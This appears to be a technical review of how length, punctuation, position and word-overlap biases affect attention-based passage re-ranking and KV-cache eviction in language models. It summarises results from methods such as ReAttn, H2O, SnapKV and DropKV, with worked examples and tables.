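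Their work also shows a risk of dividing by the full length, though in how the system scores candidate titles rather than in attention. The system adds up the log probabilities of a title's tokens. These are never positive, so long titles tend to score lower. Dividing by length is the usual fix, but it made the system recommend too many long titles, because a title's tokens are not equally informative. Once the first few words have narrowed the catalogue to a single product, the rest of its title is almost certain. Suppose one title has two tokens that score −2 each, and another has five that score −2, −2.5, −0.1, −0.1 and −0.1. The first title has the better total, −4.0 against −4.8, but the second has the better average, −0.96 against −2.

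The error goes in a different direction for attention, where averaging tends to underrate long passages by diluting the attention on a few important tokens. But the cause is similar, since in both cases dividing by the number of tokens treats them all as equally informative.

Another option is to make all the passages equally long. Li, Yang and colleagues shortened, padded or summarized product descriptions to a fixed length, but this didn't consistently improve recommendations and sometimes made them worse. Splitting long documents into equal pieces keeps all their content, but the program then has to combine the pieces' scores into one score for the document. Adding the scores brings back the original bias. Taking the highest score is safer, but a document with five pieces has five chances to score high by luck. If the errors follow a bell curve, the best of five irrelevant pieces will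 on average score about 1.2 standard deviations above a typical one. Averaging only a passage's highest attention weights has a similar weakness.

Amit Singhal, Chris Buckley and Mandar Mitra showed in 1996 how to choose between such methods using data. They grouped documents by length and compared how often a search system retrieved each group with how often documents in that group were relevant. With a standard length correction of the time, the system retrieved short documents too often and long ones too rarely, so they weakened the correction. Li, Yang and colleagues checked their own recommendations in much the same way, dividing items into five groups that each held an equal share of the correct answers. The same check would suit attention-based re-ranking, whatever formula produces the score. If documents in the longest fifth filled 40% of the top ten places but made up only 20% of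 the relevant documents, the score would be favouring long documents.

### Short passages and wrong answers

Models also seem to overlook short relevant passages when they answer questions. Bianchi, Koretsky and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in the Haystack*, hid a passage containing the answer among irrelevant documents on related topics, typically about 20,000 tokens in total. They wrote a short, a medium and a long version of each passage and tested seven models on questions about biomedicine, general knowledge and mathematics. For a biomedical question, the short version was a sentence with the answer. The medium version added the database query behind the answer, and the long version also included the rows the query returned.

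The next table shows the percentage of biomedical questions the model answered correctly when it saw only the relevant passage and when it also saw the irrelevant documents.

| Model | Short, alone | Short, among others | Long, alone | Long, among others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96 | 48 | 96 | 73 |
| GPT-4o | 98 | 77 | 100 | 98 |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 98 | 74 | 100 | 92 |

The short passage alone was nearly always enough, so the models failed because of the other documents, not because information was missing. Accuracy rose with the length of the relevant passage on all three sets of questions. On the mathematics problems, the accuracy gap between short and long versions persisted when Bianchi and colleagues increased the irrelevant text from about 25,000 to 75,000 tokens. All seven models are old, and current ones may do much better.

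The experiment measured only answers, not attention weights, so it cannot show whether length bias in attention explains these results. Bianchi and colleagues hypothesize that longer passages attract more attention because they offer more relevant tokens.

Even if longer passages did get more attention, it might be because they were more relevant. In the long biomedical passages, the database rows repeat the answer, and the query repeats the name of the gene variant in the question. This gives the model more places to find the answer and more signs that the passage is the right one. With length bias, by contrast, the extra tokens would attract attention without adding anything relevant.

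The general-knowledge questions come closer to a test of length alone. Their short version was the sentence with the answer, and the long version added the rest of its paragraph and up to eight neighbouring paragraphs from the same article, much of which would not help answer the question. Passage size mattered less here than in biomedicine and mathematics. This suggests that repetition and additional evidence account for much of the effect, since if length alone made a passage easier to find, the effect should be large here too. The comparison is imperfect because the models could answer more of these questions from memory. In all three sets, a longer relevant passage also made up a larger share of the input, and the researchers did not control for this.

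Position mattered much more for short passages. On the biomedical questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy fell from 94% when the short passage came first to 33% when it came near the end. With the long passage, accuracy fell from 84% to 65%. The short passage therefore led to higher accuracy than the long one at the start of the input and lower accuracy near the end.

Ranking errors do extra harm in systems that re-rank passages and then pass them to another model in that order. If a re-ranker that sums attention places a short relevant passage too low, the passage may land where the second model is most likely to miss it. A long passage in the same position would have a better chance of being used.

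## What errors remain after correction?

A score with no length or punctuation bias could still rank the wrong passage first, because passages also gain attention from their position in the input and from words they share with the query. A few tokens often receive so much of the attention that the remaining passages are hard to tell apart.

### Position in the input

In *Found in the Middle*, Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024) gave Vicuna 7B, an early open chat model, a question and twenty documents, only one of which contained the answer. Documents near the beginning and end of the input got more attention than those in the middle. This pattern remained after they shuffled the documents, so content was not the cause. Length cannot explain it either, because they averaged attention over each document's tokens.

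They modelled the attention that document $d$ receives at position $k$ as a sum:

$$\mathrm{Attn}(d, k) = \mathrm{rel}(d) + \mathrm{bias}(k) + \varepsilon$$

Here $\mathrm{rel}(d)$ is the document's relevance, $\mathrm{bias}(k)$ is the effect of its position and $\varepsilon$ is noise. This method measures the bias by putting a meaningless dummy document at each position and recording the attention it receives. Subtracting this from a real document's attention at the same position leaves the real document's relevance plus a constant. Unlike the empty-query correction, which replaces only the query, this method keeps the query and replaces the documents. It needs an extra run through the model for every position.

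When the answer was in the middle of twenty documents, raw attention ranked the right document in the top three 21% of the time, compared with 15% for a random order. The subtraction raised this to 68%. Vicuna is an old model, but the result shows that position can almost completely hide a usable signal.

Whether position adds to attention or multiplies it is less clear. Hsieh and colleagues tested how well the additive model predicted differences between documents and found a rank correlation of 0.76. A log-linear version, in which position multiplies attention, reached 0.75. Multiplication is plausible because adding a constant to a token's score before the softmax multiplies the exponential of that score.

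This matters for the empty-query correction, which also subtracts. Suppose a position near the end triples a passage's attention. A relevant passage in the middle doubles its attention under the real query, and an irrelevant one near the end gains half as much again because it shares a word with the query. With invented numbers:

| Passage | Under "N/A" | Under the real query | Difference | Ratio |
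|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant, in the middle | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 2.0 |
| Irrelevant, near the end | 0.030 | 0.045 | 0.015 | 1.5 |

Subtraction ranks the irrelevant passage first and division ranks the relevant one first. If position adds a fixed amount instead, subtraction is the right choice.

### Where the U-shape comes from

Part of the pattern may come from the architecture. MIT's *Unpacking the bias of large language models* (2025) describes a theoretical analysis in which the causal mask biases the model towards the beginning of the input, even when the training data has no such bias, and extra layers strengthen the effect. For example, suppose a model has two layers and an input of four tokens, and each token attends equally to itself and to every token before it. In the second layer, the last token gives each of the four tokens a weight of 0.25, but by then all four vectors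 contain information from the first token. If we add up all the paths, the first token supplies 52% of the result, the second 27%, the third 15% and the last 6%.

*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) extended this kind of calculation to deep models with residual connections, which add each token's old vector to its new one. These connections help the most recent tokens keep their influence, which explains why the U also rises at the end of the input. The U-shape was present before any training, and standard training did not remove it.

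However, both analyses concern a token's influence through all the layers, whereas a re-ranker uses the attention weights directly. In the example, the last token gives every token the same weight, so ranking by those weights would not favor tokens at the beginning.

In *Attention Basin*, Yi, Ling and colleagues (2026) measured attention weights in ten models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. The first and last documents in a list received more attention from the question than those in between. When they removed all punctuation, capital letters and labels such as "Document [1]", so that the documents ran together, this U-shaped pattern disappeared and the models favoured text near the end.

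Position bias and punctuation may be connected, since punctuation helps a model recognize where one document ends and the next begins. But Yi and colleagues removed all three kinds of cue at once, which produced text unlike most of the models' training data, so the experiment cannot show how much punctuation contributed.

They also found that attention in the shallowest layers was the best indicator of a model's preferred positions. That may be one reason a few heads from the middle layers rank passages better than attention summed over every layer.

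Researchers disagree about how much position matters in practice. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) notes that the shape of the bias varies with the model and the input length. It also cites evidence that the effect becomes marginal in practical retrieval, where position affects distracting passages as well as relevant ones.

A bias toward the end of the input can raise scores on ranking benchmarks. In-context re-ranking (ICR) puts the retriever's first choice last, next to the query, so this bias partly reproduces the retriever's order. Removing the bias could lower the benchmark score while making the ranking depend more on content.

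Wang and colleagues found that passages in the middle receive nearly identical scores even after the empty-query correction, but the same overlap makes this finding harder to interpret. They define the middle by BM25 rank (11th to 30th out of forty), so these passages are in the middle of the input and also tend to be moderately relevant. Either their position or their relevance could make the scores similar. The relevant passages in this group can still be distinguished from the irrelevant ones, because the heads that Wang and colleagues trained in Qwen3-4B moved 57% of the relevant passages into the top quarter and only 14% of the irrelevant ones.

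### Words shared with the query

ICR's top-ranked passage for the false claim "Jeb Bush's mother is Laura Bush" was about Miss Beazley, a dog that belonged to George W. and Laura Bush. Wang and colleagues attribute the error mainly to the matching name.

Shared words are also one of the main ways models find information in a long input. Oskin hid a seven-digit code in a long text, attached to a particular word, and added three decoys of the same form. When the question used that word, Llama-3.1 70B found the code in 77 of 82 cases from 128,000 tokens away. When the question described the same thing without using any of the same content words, the model never found the code.

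Most re-ranking prompts are much shorter, and models answer descriptive questions better over short distances. At 5,000 tokens, the 70-billion-parameter model answered 84% of these questions correctly, but Llama-3.1 8B, which many of the ranking experiments use, answered only 44%. A correction that ignored shared words would therefore remove much of what these models rely on.

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, shows that text overlapping with the question causes far more errors when it contradicts the correct answer. Each input contained a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and a question about the river's code. Statements that gave codes for other nouns reduced accuracy only slightly, even though they shared nearly all of the question's words. In inputs of up to about 2,000 tokens, five small models were right 97% to 100% of the time when nothing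 contradicted the correct statement, but only 25% to 52% of the time when another statement gave the river a different code.

Some of that loss was unavoidable, since nothing in the input indicated which code was correct. Ranking a contradictory statement about the river highly is not clearly a mistake, because the statement is on topic. Overlap in common words hardly mattered, which is a more useful result for ranking. But Liu measured attention only in the eight heads that attended most to the correct statement, and a sum over all heads may respond more to common words.

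### How ReAttn reweights the scores

Tian and colleagues try to reduce the effect of shared words and the concentration of attention on a few tokens. Their method, ReAttn, needs no training and starts with the token scores that remain after ICR's subtraction and filter.

The first step borrows inverse document frequency from traditional search, where a word counts for less if many documents contain it. If a token in a passage also appears in the query, ReAttn multiplies its score by

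$$w(t) = \frac{\log\frac{N+1}{\mathrm{df}(t)+1}}{\log(N+1)}$$

where $N$ is the number of candidates and $\mathrm{df}(t)$ is the number that contain token $t$. Tokens that are not in the query keep their full score. With 200 candidates, a query word found in only one of them keeps 87% of its score, a word found in half of them keeps 13%, and a word found in all of them keeps nothing.

The method then adds up the reweighted scores to get a base score $B_i$ for passage $i$, and measures how evenly the passage's tokens contribute to it:

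$$E_i = -\frac{\sum_j p_{i,j}\log p_{i,j}}{\log n_i}, \qquad p_{i,j} = \frac{\tilde{s}_{i,j}}{B_i}$$

Here $\tilde{s}_{i,j}$ is the reweighted score of token $j$ and $n_i$ is the number of tokens left after the filter. $E_i$ is the normalized entropy. It is 0 if a single token has the whole score and 1 if all the tokens have equal scores. (The formula needs scores that are not negative, so a program has to drop or reset any that the subtraction has made negative.)

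The final score is proportional to

$$B_i\,\big(1 + E_i - \bar{E}\big)$$

where $\bar{E}$ is the average entropy of the candidates, weighted by their base scores. Passages whose scores are spread more evenly than average move up, and passages that depend on a few tokens move down.

Suppose the query is "Who managed Elvis" and there are three candidates. "Elvis" appears in all three, so its weight is 0. "Managed" appears in one, so its weight is $\log 2/\log 4 = 0.5$. These are invented token scores after the empty-query correction:

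| Passage | Token scores | Total | After reweighting | Entropy | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parker guided Elvis | 0.04, 0.03, 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.62 | 56% |
| Elvis loved Graceland | 0.12, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.63 | 16% |
| Elvis managed alone | 0.06, 0.06, 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.51 | 28% |

The relevant passage, about Elvis's manager Tom Parker, rises from last place to first. The word weights cause the entire rise, while the entropy step changes each score by less than 8%.

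The example also shows that ReAttn risks discarding useful attention. "Elvis" comes last in the first passage, so its vector can contain the information that Parker guided him, and the query may attend to it for that reason. ReAttn discards this attention because the word itself is common. According to Liu's results, overlap in common words is also the less harmful kind, at least in the best heads.

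The formula applies to punctuation as it does to any other token. Claims in the fact-checking collection FEVER end with a full stop, and nearly every candidate contains one, so for these queries ReAttn removes almost all the attention to full stops, including any that reflects information stored there. Full stops keep their scores when the query ends with a question mark.

### What ReAttn gains

Tian and colleagues tested ReAttn on eleven collections, reordering the top 200 passages from BM25. They applied it to all heads, as in ICR, and to the QR heads. On two of the three models they also tested each step alone. The scores are average nDCG@10:

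| Model and heads | Without ReAttn | Word weights only | Entropy only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 3B, all heads | 46.5 | 46.8 | 46.8 | 47.3 |
| Llama-3.2 3B, QR heads | 48.6 | 49.1 | 49.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, all heads | 48.5 | – | – | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, QR heads | 50.0 | – | – | 50.9 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B, all heads | 43.0 | 43.6 | 43.6 | 44.0 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B, QR heads | 44.2 | 44.8 | 44.8 | 45.3 |

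The full method adds 0.7 to 1.1 points. (The eleven scores listed for Llama-3.1 8B with all heads average 48.9 rather than 49.3, which would make that gain 0.4.) These gains are small, but ReAttn improved the score on every collection in all six comparisons. With the 3-billion-parameter model, using QR heads instead of all heads made a bigger difference of 2.1 points.

Each step alone adds 0.3 to 0.6 points, and their effects mostly add up, so they seem to correct different errors. The word weights help more than the entropy step on DBPedia-Entity, where many candidates repeat the name in the query. With the smaller Llama model and all heads, the weights added 1.3 points and the entropy step added 0.8. On SciDocs, a collection of scientific papers, the word weights alone lowered the score by 0.1 points. Tian and colleagues suspect that the weights penalize technical terms that are common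 among the candidates but still informative.

### Is concentration an error?

The entropy step gives a passage less credit if only a few tokens receive most of its attention, but a short answer may well depend on a few tokens. *Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference* (2025) reports that a very small number of tokens normally receive most of a model's attention, and that tokens in the correct document receive more of it on average. Concentrated attention can therefore be a sign that the model has found the answer.

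Wang and colleagues instead favor concentrated attention, choosing heads partly for low entropy, which means that a head focuses on few tokens in the whole input. When they left this criterion out, their smallest model's score on Natural Questions fell from 43.3 to 39.5. The two methods need not conflict, because a head can concentrate on one passage while spreading its attention within that passage. Still, the results from Wang and colleagues make it hard to treat concentration as an error in general.

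The entropy weight may also depend on passage length. If $k$ tokens share a passage's score equally and the other tokens score nothing, the entropy is $\log k / \log n$. Here are three cases, with an average entropy of 0.46:

| Passage | Tokens | Tokens with a score | Entropy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 20 | 4 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| Long, score in one place | 200 | 4 | 0.26 | 0.80 |
| Long, score spread out | 200 | 40 | 0.70 | 1.24 |

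Dividing by $\log n$ keeps the entropy between 0 and 1, but it does not make passages of different lengths comparable. When the answer is in one place, the long passage loses 20%, while the short passage loses nothing with the same four tokens. If a fifth of the tokens in each passage have a score, the long one gains 24%. In this example, the long passage needs about 12 equally scored tokens to get the same weight as the short one with four.

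The gain is more worrying than the loss because it would add to the advantage that long irrelevant passages already have when attention is summed.

The ablation gives weak evidence that length could be involved. With the smaller Llama model and all heads, the entropy step helped more than the word weights on two collections of news articles, Robust04 (0.4 points against 0.1) and News (0.6 against 0.2). Tian and colleagues attribute this to attention becoming too concentrated in long documents. But a weight that changes with length would also have its largest effect on collections with long documents, and they report no results by length. Comparing the average entropy weight of short and long irrelevant passages would help determine whether the weight depends on length.

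### When correcting for position was not enough

Attention sorting moves the documents that receive the most attention to the end of the input. In June 2026, Tang and colleagues tested whether removing position bias would let it work in one round instead of five.

Their correction estimates the bias separately for each prompt. It excludes the documents with the most attention, since these may be relevant, then groups the rest by position and takes the median or mean attention in each group. It then subtracts this estimate from each document's score or divides the score by it.

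| Model | One round | One round, corrected | Five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, 32K version | 94.8% | 94.8% | 95.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, 64K version (YaRN) | 47.2% | 55.8% | 70.7% |

On the first model, the correction changed none of the 600 results. There was almost nothing left to correct, because one ordinary round had already moved the right document to position 165 out of 166 on average. On the second model, the correction closed only 37% of the gap to the results of five rounds.

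The paper discloses that an automated research system did most of the work, though human authors confirmed that the results came from real runs. The evidence is narrow because both models are from the Llama 2 generation and the only benchmark was a set of questions about fictional people. The system also chose the correction's settings using the same data it used to report the results. This probably exaggerates the gain, but it strengthens the negative conclusion, because most of the gap remained even with these favourable settings.

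More rounds helped when the correction did not, but Tang and colleagues did not measure the cause. One possibility is that a distant document's signal is too weak to separate from noise. Suppose the relevant document gets 0.0012 of the attention, while irrelevant ones near it get between 0.0008 and 0.0014. A correction that depends only on position changes all of them by nearly the same amount, so it cannot put the relevant document first. Moving the document closer to the question could make the model attend to it more strongly, which would give the next round a clearer signal.

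### What a correction must show

A higher average nDCG@10 shows that a correction is useful, but not that it has removed the error it targets. ReAttn's gain of about one point could come from less word matching, a change in how it treats long documents, or both.

A direct test for remaining bias would use candidate passages that are all irrelevant to the query. Researchers could shuffle them many times and check whether the corrected scores still depend on position, length or the number of punctuation marks. Any such dependence would be bias, because the passages would not differ in relevance. A correction could pass this test by making every score equal, so researchers would also need to check that it ranks relevant passages above irrelevant ones.

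Word matching needs a separate test, because words shared by a question and a passage are often real evidence that the passage is relevant. The test could pair a passage that answers the question in different words with one of the same length that repeats the question's words without answering it. Each pair should appear in both orders, so that position cannot decide the result. If the scores are trustworthy, the passage that answers the question should score higher in both orders.

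Researchers should also choose the settings on different questions from the ones they test on. This matters even for the basic choice of how to remove the bias, because Tang and colleagues settled on subtraction for one model and division for the other.

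## Is the bias harmful when attention decides what a model keeps in memory?

A re-ranker that puts a passage too low because of its length or punctuation still leaves it in the input. If a program uses the same attention weights to decide which tokens to delete from the model's memory, the mistake is permanent. However, while a ranking should reflect how relevant each passage is, the memory has to hold whatever the model needs to keep working, which may include tokens that carry almost no information.

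### Why the memory fills up

A model stores the key and value vectors of earlier tokens in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them. Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft, has 32 layers of 32 heads, and each head stores two vectors of 96 numbers for every token. At two bytes per number, this comes to almost 400 kilobytes per token. *DropKV* (Zhang, Gurses and colleagues, 2026) puts the total for an input of 128,000 tokens at about 48 GB, compared with roughly 7 GB for the model itself. Many newer models share these vectors between heads, but their caches still grow with every token.

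Eviction methods set a budget and delete the stored vectors of tokens that seem unimportant. Other methods keep the whole cache and read only part of it at each step, which saves computation but not memory.

### Adding up attention over time

An influential early method came from Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *H2O*. It works separately in each head:

1. Whenever the model processes a token, the program adds the attention that token gives to each earlier token to a running total.
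2. When the cache exceeds its budget, the program finds the token with the lowest total, leaving out a reserved group of recent tokens.
3. It deletes that token's key and value vectors, and the model continues.

OPT-30B, an open model from Meta, did about as well on six tasks with a fifth of the cache as with all of it. Its accuracy fell drastically when the researchers instead hid the tokens with the highest attention totals. The model evidently needed those tokens, but the test does not show whether it needed their content.

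A running total also has its own bias. Suppose the input is "Elvis sang. Room nine." and each token attends to itself and to every token before it. The first column of numbers shows the totals if each token divides its attention evenly. In the other two columns, each full stop gets twice the weight of a word.

| Token | Total, even attention | Total, full stops doubled | From the last token only, full stops doubled |
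|---|---|---|---|
| Elvis | 2.45 | 2.24 | 0.125 |
| sang | 1.45 | 1.24 | 0.125 |
| . | 0.95 | 1.48 | 0.250 |
| Room | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.125 |
| nine | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.125 |
| . | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.250 |

Early tokens have higher attention totals because more tokens can attend to them, and because attention is split among fewer tokens at the start of a text, which makes each weight larger. Doubling the weight of full stops raises the first one's total above that of "sang". A three-token cache then keeps "Elvis", "sang" and the first full stop, and loses the room number. H2O reserves space for recent tokens, which would protect the end of a long text but not its middle.

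Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) proved in *AhaKV* that this happens on average when queries and keys are random. The expected total falls from one token to the next by the average weight that the earlier token gives itself. With even attention, the drops are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, as in the table. They also found that, in one head of a Llama 2 model on a 3,600-token text, H2O deleted a disproportionate share of the tokens after position 1,500.

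### Letting the end of the prompt choose

*SnapKV* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) avoids the running total. After the model has processed the whole prompt, the method adds up only the attention that the last few tokens give to each earlier token. Each of these last tokens can attend to all the text before it, so early tokens no longer gain from having more terms in their sums. The last column of the table shows the simplest case, which counts only the final token's attention. Early tokens have no advantage there, but the full stops still score twice as much as any word.

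The program then smooths the scores over neighbouring tokens, because otherwise a head might keep the country code of a phone number and lose the rest. Each head then keeps its highest-scoring tokens and the last few tokens of the prompt. Smoothing also adds some of a full stop's high score to the words beside it, so attention to punctuation can help preserve the end of a sentence.

In one test, a model with a cache of 1,024 prompt tokens had to find a sentence hidden in a long document. It succeeded in documents of up to 140,000 tokens and was only slightly less accurate in those of 140,000 to 380,000 tokens.

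The method depends on the question being at the end of the prompt. Li, Huang and colleagues found that different questions about the same document led to different choices of tokens. In *Trust the Mass*, Shi and Gu (2026) found that compressing the document before the question arrived lowered Llama-3.1 8B's retrieval accuracy by 87.6 points. This is a serious problem for chat systems that compress a document once and then use it to answer many questions.

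KVzip, a method from 2025, scores tokens without needing a question. It has the model reproduce the document and scores each token by the highest attention that token receives in the process. Shi and Gu compared this score with SnapKV's, compressing the cache to 128 tokens per head before the question arrived. KVzip's score did 10.8 points better on RULER, a set of artificial long-input tests, but computing it took 9 to 14 times as long as processing the document normally.

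Anyone comparing methods also needs to check how much memory each one actually saves. Shi and Gu found that a popular testing library left the full cache in memory for methods that give some heads more memory than others. When they forced every head to stay within the same budget, scores fell by 14 to 62 points on average, depending on the test.

### Why an empty token can be worth keeping

*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* tests whether a text's first tokens matter for their content or for their role in attention. Llama 2 13B read a book with only the latest 1,024 tokens in its cache, and its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token, was 5,158. When the cache held the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, perplexity was 5.4. Replacing those first four tokens with newlines gave 5.6, so performance depended on having tokens in those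 positions but hardly on what the tokens were.

Goel, Park and colleagues (2025), in *CAOTE*, give a formula that explains how deleting an almost empty token can do so much damage. When a program deletes token $j$, the remaining weights must again sum to one, so each grows by a factor of $1/(1-a_j)$. The head's output then changes by

$$\Delta_j = \frac{a_j}{1-a_j}\,\lVert o - v_j \rVert$$

where $a_j$ is the token's weight, $v_j$ is its value vector and $o$ is the output before the deletion.

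The earlier example of a full stop with a large weight and a tiny value vector shows the effect. The last column applies the formula:

| Token | Weight | Weight × length of value vector | Change in output if deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elvis | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| sang | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| . | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.95 |

A bias that causes errors in a re-ranker can still help an eviction method decide which tokens to keep. The full stop's weight of 0.8 would mislead a ranking, but it is a good reason to keep the full stop in the cache, since deleting it changes the output about five times as much as deleting "Elvis".

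Shi and Gu tested how well attention weights show which tokens to keep when the program already knows which token is attending. They took 220,656 sets of attention weights from eight models and kept between 4 and 32 tokens from each. Keeping the tokens with the largest weights was nearly the best possible choice, and the best alternative they found removed a median of only 2% to 5% of the remaining error. SnapKV, which relies on attention from the end of the prompt, had about twice as much error. This was mainly because later tokens do not attend to exactly the same places, so the difficulty is mostly in predicting future attention.

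These results concern the output of single heads, which may not affect the answer much. According to *When to Evict, Not What to Keep* (2026), when SnapKV kept 128 tokens per head, it missed an average of 16.7% of the attention that Llama-3.1 8B would have used while generating. Choosing different tokens to recover that attention did not improve the answers.

Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AvoKV-E*, instead measured how much the model's predictions changed when they deleted 5,440 stored tokens, one at a time, from worked solutions to maths problems. Attention alone scored a token that was damaging to delete above a harmless one 89% of the time. That is good evidence for using attention, though a list of the highest-scoring tokens still missed 38% of those most damaging to delete.

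### What the budget leaves out

Keeping a few sinks takes almost no memory, and Su and colleagues describe it as a common practice in cache compression. Keeping ordinary punctuation takes much more. If one token in twenty is a punctuation mark, an input of 128,000 tokens contains 6,400 punctuation marks. Keeping them all would fill a cache limited to 5% of the input's tokens, leaving no room for words.

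Sinks and recent text are not enough to answer questions about the rest of the input. Zhang, Gurses and colleagues tested several methods on RULER with 128,000 tokens and a 5% budget. With StreamingLLM, which keeps only the first and most recent tokens, Llama-3.1 8B retrieved between 4% and 6% of the hidden facts, about what one would expect if it succeeded only when the fact was in the 5% of the text kept. With SnapKV, it retrieved nearly all of them in most of the same tests.

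Using attention to choose which tokens to keep can cause other problems. *Beyond Mean Attention* (2026) reports that the highest-scoring tokens are often near-duplicates, so a small cache can fill up with copies of one important region while other evidence is lost. Eviction can also delete instructions. *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (2025) found that models leaked their system prompts, the operator's hidden instructions, after compression. Forcing the cache to keep selected instruction tokens reduced the problem without using more memory.

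Average scores can hide such failures. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) cites results in which models with a quarter of the cache kept 96% to 99% of their quality on broad benchmarks. Such a model may still have discarded the one phone number a user needs.

None of these experiments measures how often punctuation takes the place of a useful word in memory. Researchers could test this by removing the punctuation that SnapKV selects, except for the sinks, and filling the freed slots with the next-highest-scoring words. If answers improved, the extra attention to punctuation was wasting memory. If they got worse, the model was using those marks, either for the information stored in them or to absorb attention.

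### Does the size of the value vector help?

Several researchers have tried to identify empty tokens by their value vectors. Guo, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2024), in *Attention Score is not All You Need for Token Importance Indicator*, scored each token by multiplying its attention by the size of its value vector (the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries). Sinks had tiny value vectors in most layers, so using this score alone could have led to their deletion. The method therefore always keeps the first 20 tokens with Llama 2 and the first 40 with Vicuna.

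They tested it with half the cache on sixteen tasks from LongBench, a benchmark of questions, summaries and other work with long texts. Scissorhands is another attention-based method, which adds up attention over recent tokens. These are the average scores:

| Model | Full cache | H2O | H2O with value size | Scissorhands | Scissorhands with value size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32.7 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.7 | 32.4 |
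| Vicuna 7B | 31.8 | 30.5 | 31.5 | 29.7 | 31.3 |

The new versions gained 0.4 to 1.6 points, which is a large part of the loss from eviction. But only the new versions always kept the first 20 or 40 tokens, which could explain some of the improvement.

Goel and colleagues used their formula for the change in output, which does not have this problem with sinks. With a cache of 2,048 tokens on Llama-3.1 8B, the formula raised H2O's LongBench average from 16.9 to 33.3, but SnapKV's only from 39.6 to 40.1. With the full cache, the average was 49.2. Value vectors helped more when the attention score was poor to begin with.

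DropKV, published in October 2026, gets more out of nearly the same formula. It calculates the change in output for each of the last eight tokens of the prompt, squares these changes and adds them up. The next table shows the averages on RULER with 128,000 tokens and a 5% budget:

| Model | Full cache | SnapKV | DropKV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 84.8 | 79.6 | 82.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, long-input version | 87.0 | 76.7 | 83.8 |
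| Mistral 7B, long-input version | 89.0 | 77.7 | 85.4 |

Two of the eleven tests account for nearly all of this gain. In one, the model must copy a long random code, and in the other, it must find the right statement among many similar ones. On the copying test, Qwen scored 16.4 with SnapKV and 81.6 with DropKV.

Squaring may be part of the reason. A token that gets a weight of 0.08 from only one of the eight tokens has the same sum as a token that gets 0.01 from each of them, but its sum of squares is eight times as large. DropKV therefore favours tokens that matter a lot to a single part of the question. CriticalKV, another method that uses value vectors, stayed within one point of SnapKV on all three models, so using value vectors does not guarantee an improvement. Squaring SnapKV's attention weights without using the value vectors would show how much of DropKV's gain comes from each change.

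Large value vectors seem to matter more when a model writes out long solutions. In *Value-Aware Stochastic KV Cache Eviction for Reasoning Models*, Chang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B school maths problems and a cache budget of 512 tokens. When they deleted the tokens with the largest value vectors, accuracy fell to 14.3% and the model often repeated itself without reaching an answer. Deleting tokens at random gave an accuracy of about 53%. SnapKV scored 64.3%, and reserving half of its budget for the largest value vectors raised this to 80.5%, compared with 88.4% for the full cache.

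Multiplying value size by attention may fail to protect such tokens, because the product is close to zero when a token has received almost no attention recently, even if its value vector is huge. Yu and colleagues therefore add a separate term for value size. On 500 maths problems with budgets of 256, 512 and 1,024 tokens, this term raised accuracy by 1.6 to 2.6 points. Another term, which avoids keeping tokens with similar key vectors, raised it by 6.2 to 8.0 points. The model attempted each problem only once, so the smaller gains could partly be chance, though they appeared at all three budgets.

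There is also evidence against using value size. *KVCompose* (2025) found that value vectors varied in length by a factor of up to about 100, but concluded from its tests that attention alone was reliable enough. Protecting unusually large value vectors is fairly well supported for models that write long solutions. Multiplying every weight by value size is harder to justify because it gives the wrong result for sinks.

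### Keeping or dropping whole chunks

Deleting single tokens can leave fragments of sentences, so some methods keep or drop whole chunks. *ChunkKV* (2025) scores chunks by the attention they get from the end of the prompt. If all chunks are the same length, adding up the scores in a chunk or averaging them makes no difference. *Forget Without Compromise* (2026), for example, uses blocks of 32 tokens.

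Choosing between the sum and the average of a chunk's attention matters when chunks follow sentences or paragraphs, because their lengths vary. A sum favours long chunks, as it does in re-ranking, but here a long chunk also takes up more of the memory budget. Suppose the cache has room for 100 tokens. One chunk of 100 tokens has 0.30 of the attention, and five chunks of 20 tokens have 0.10 each. Ranking by the sum keeps the long chunk, with 0.30 of the attention, while ranking by the average keeps the five short ones, with 0.50 in total. Dividing by length is easier to defend for memory than for ranking because each token takes up the same amount of space.

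Averaging can still lose an important phrase. If five tokens in the long chunk receive 0.25 of the attention, the chunk's average remains low and the program deletes the whole chunk. Selecting single tokens would have saved the phrase, and so would cutting the chunk into pieces of 20 tokens, because the piece with the phrase would have by far the highest average.

*SemantiCache* (2026) divides the text at punctuation marks and other delimiters, then merges similar tokens within each chunk, so it doesn't have to rank chunks of different lengths and delete some. It also keeps the delimiters' key and value vectors, so the number of delimiters sets a minimum size for the cache. In a text with many short sentences, the delimiters could take up much of a small cache budget.
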